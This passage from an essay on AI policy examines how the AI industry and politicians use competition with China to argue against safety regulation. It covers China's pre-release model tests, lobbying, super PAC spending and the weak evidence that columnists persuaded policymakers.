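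China's experience is another reason to doubt that a short review would make the United States lose the race. Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to register generative AI models and test them before public release. A model must give "correct" answers to at least 90 percent of thousands of questions, many politically sensitive. Some companies waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Yet Chinese companies largely caught up with American ones in the following years.

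Sheehan does not claim that the rules helped them. He thinks money, researchers and computing power matter far more, and he credits the same factors for America's renewed advantage with Mythos. His example shows that a country can regulate heavily and still progress quickly, though China might have progressed even faster without the censorship tests.

### The industry's use of the argument

American companies were using China as an argument against regulation well before ChatGPT. In 2018, Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technology such as facial recognition could make Americans fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI plan and invoked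 it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data.

Politicians make the same case. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

Leading the Future, the political action network that warns of Chinese superiority, has brought that argument into elections. Fortune (2025) reported that Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz backed its launch in August 2025 with more than $100 million, and that it promised to support friendly candidates from both parties.

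Before the March 2026 Texas primary, one of its affiliates ran an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that the advertisement never mentioned AI but praised Gober's support for technology investment to "defeat China". Its makers presumably thought that defeating China would appeal to Republican voters more than AI would.

The network still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after giving $20 million to two affiliates that spring. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that candidates were not yet clearly winning or losing on AI alone. The spending shows how useful the industry expects the China argument to be, but it doesn't measure how many votes the argument has changed.

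### Whether columns persuaded policymakers

There is good evidence that policymakers used the China argument, and some evidence that they believed it. Biden's senior officials brought up China in every background conversation with Axios reporters. Private remarks like these are better evidence of belief than a speech, though officials also use such conversations to shape coverage.

Evidence that columnists persuaded them is much weaker. Reporters traced the pressure behind the postponed order to phone calls from Sacks and technology executives, and none mentioned a column. Friedman had praised Trump earlier that month for considering government review of new models, but Trump still weakened the plan. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had asked for mandatory testing and did not get it either.

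The timing also makes it unlikely that columnists started the argument. Altman made his "Manhattan Project" pitch to intelligence officials in 2017, and Zuckerberg spoke to the Senate the next year. Columnists may have made the idea more respectable or kept it in front of officials who already held it, but that would be hard to detect. The best evidence would be a memo or draft that borrowed from a column, or an official's account of changing their mind after reading one.
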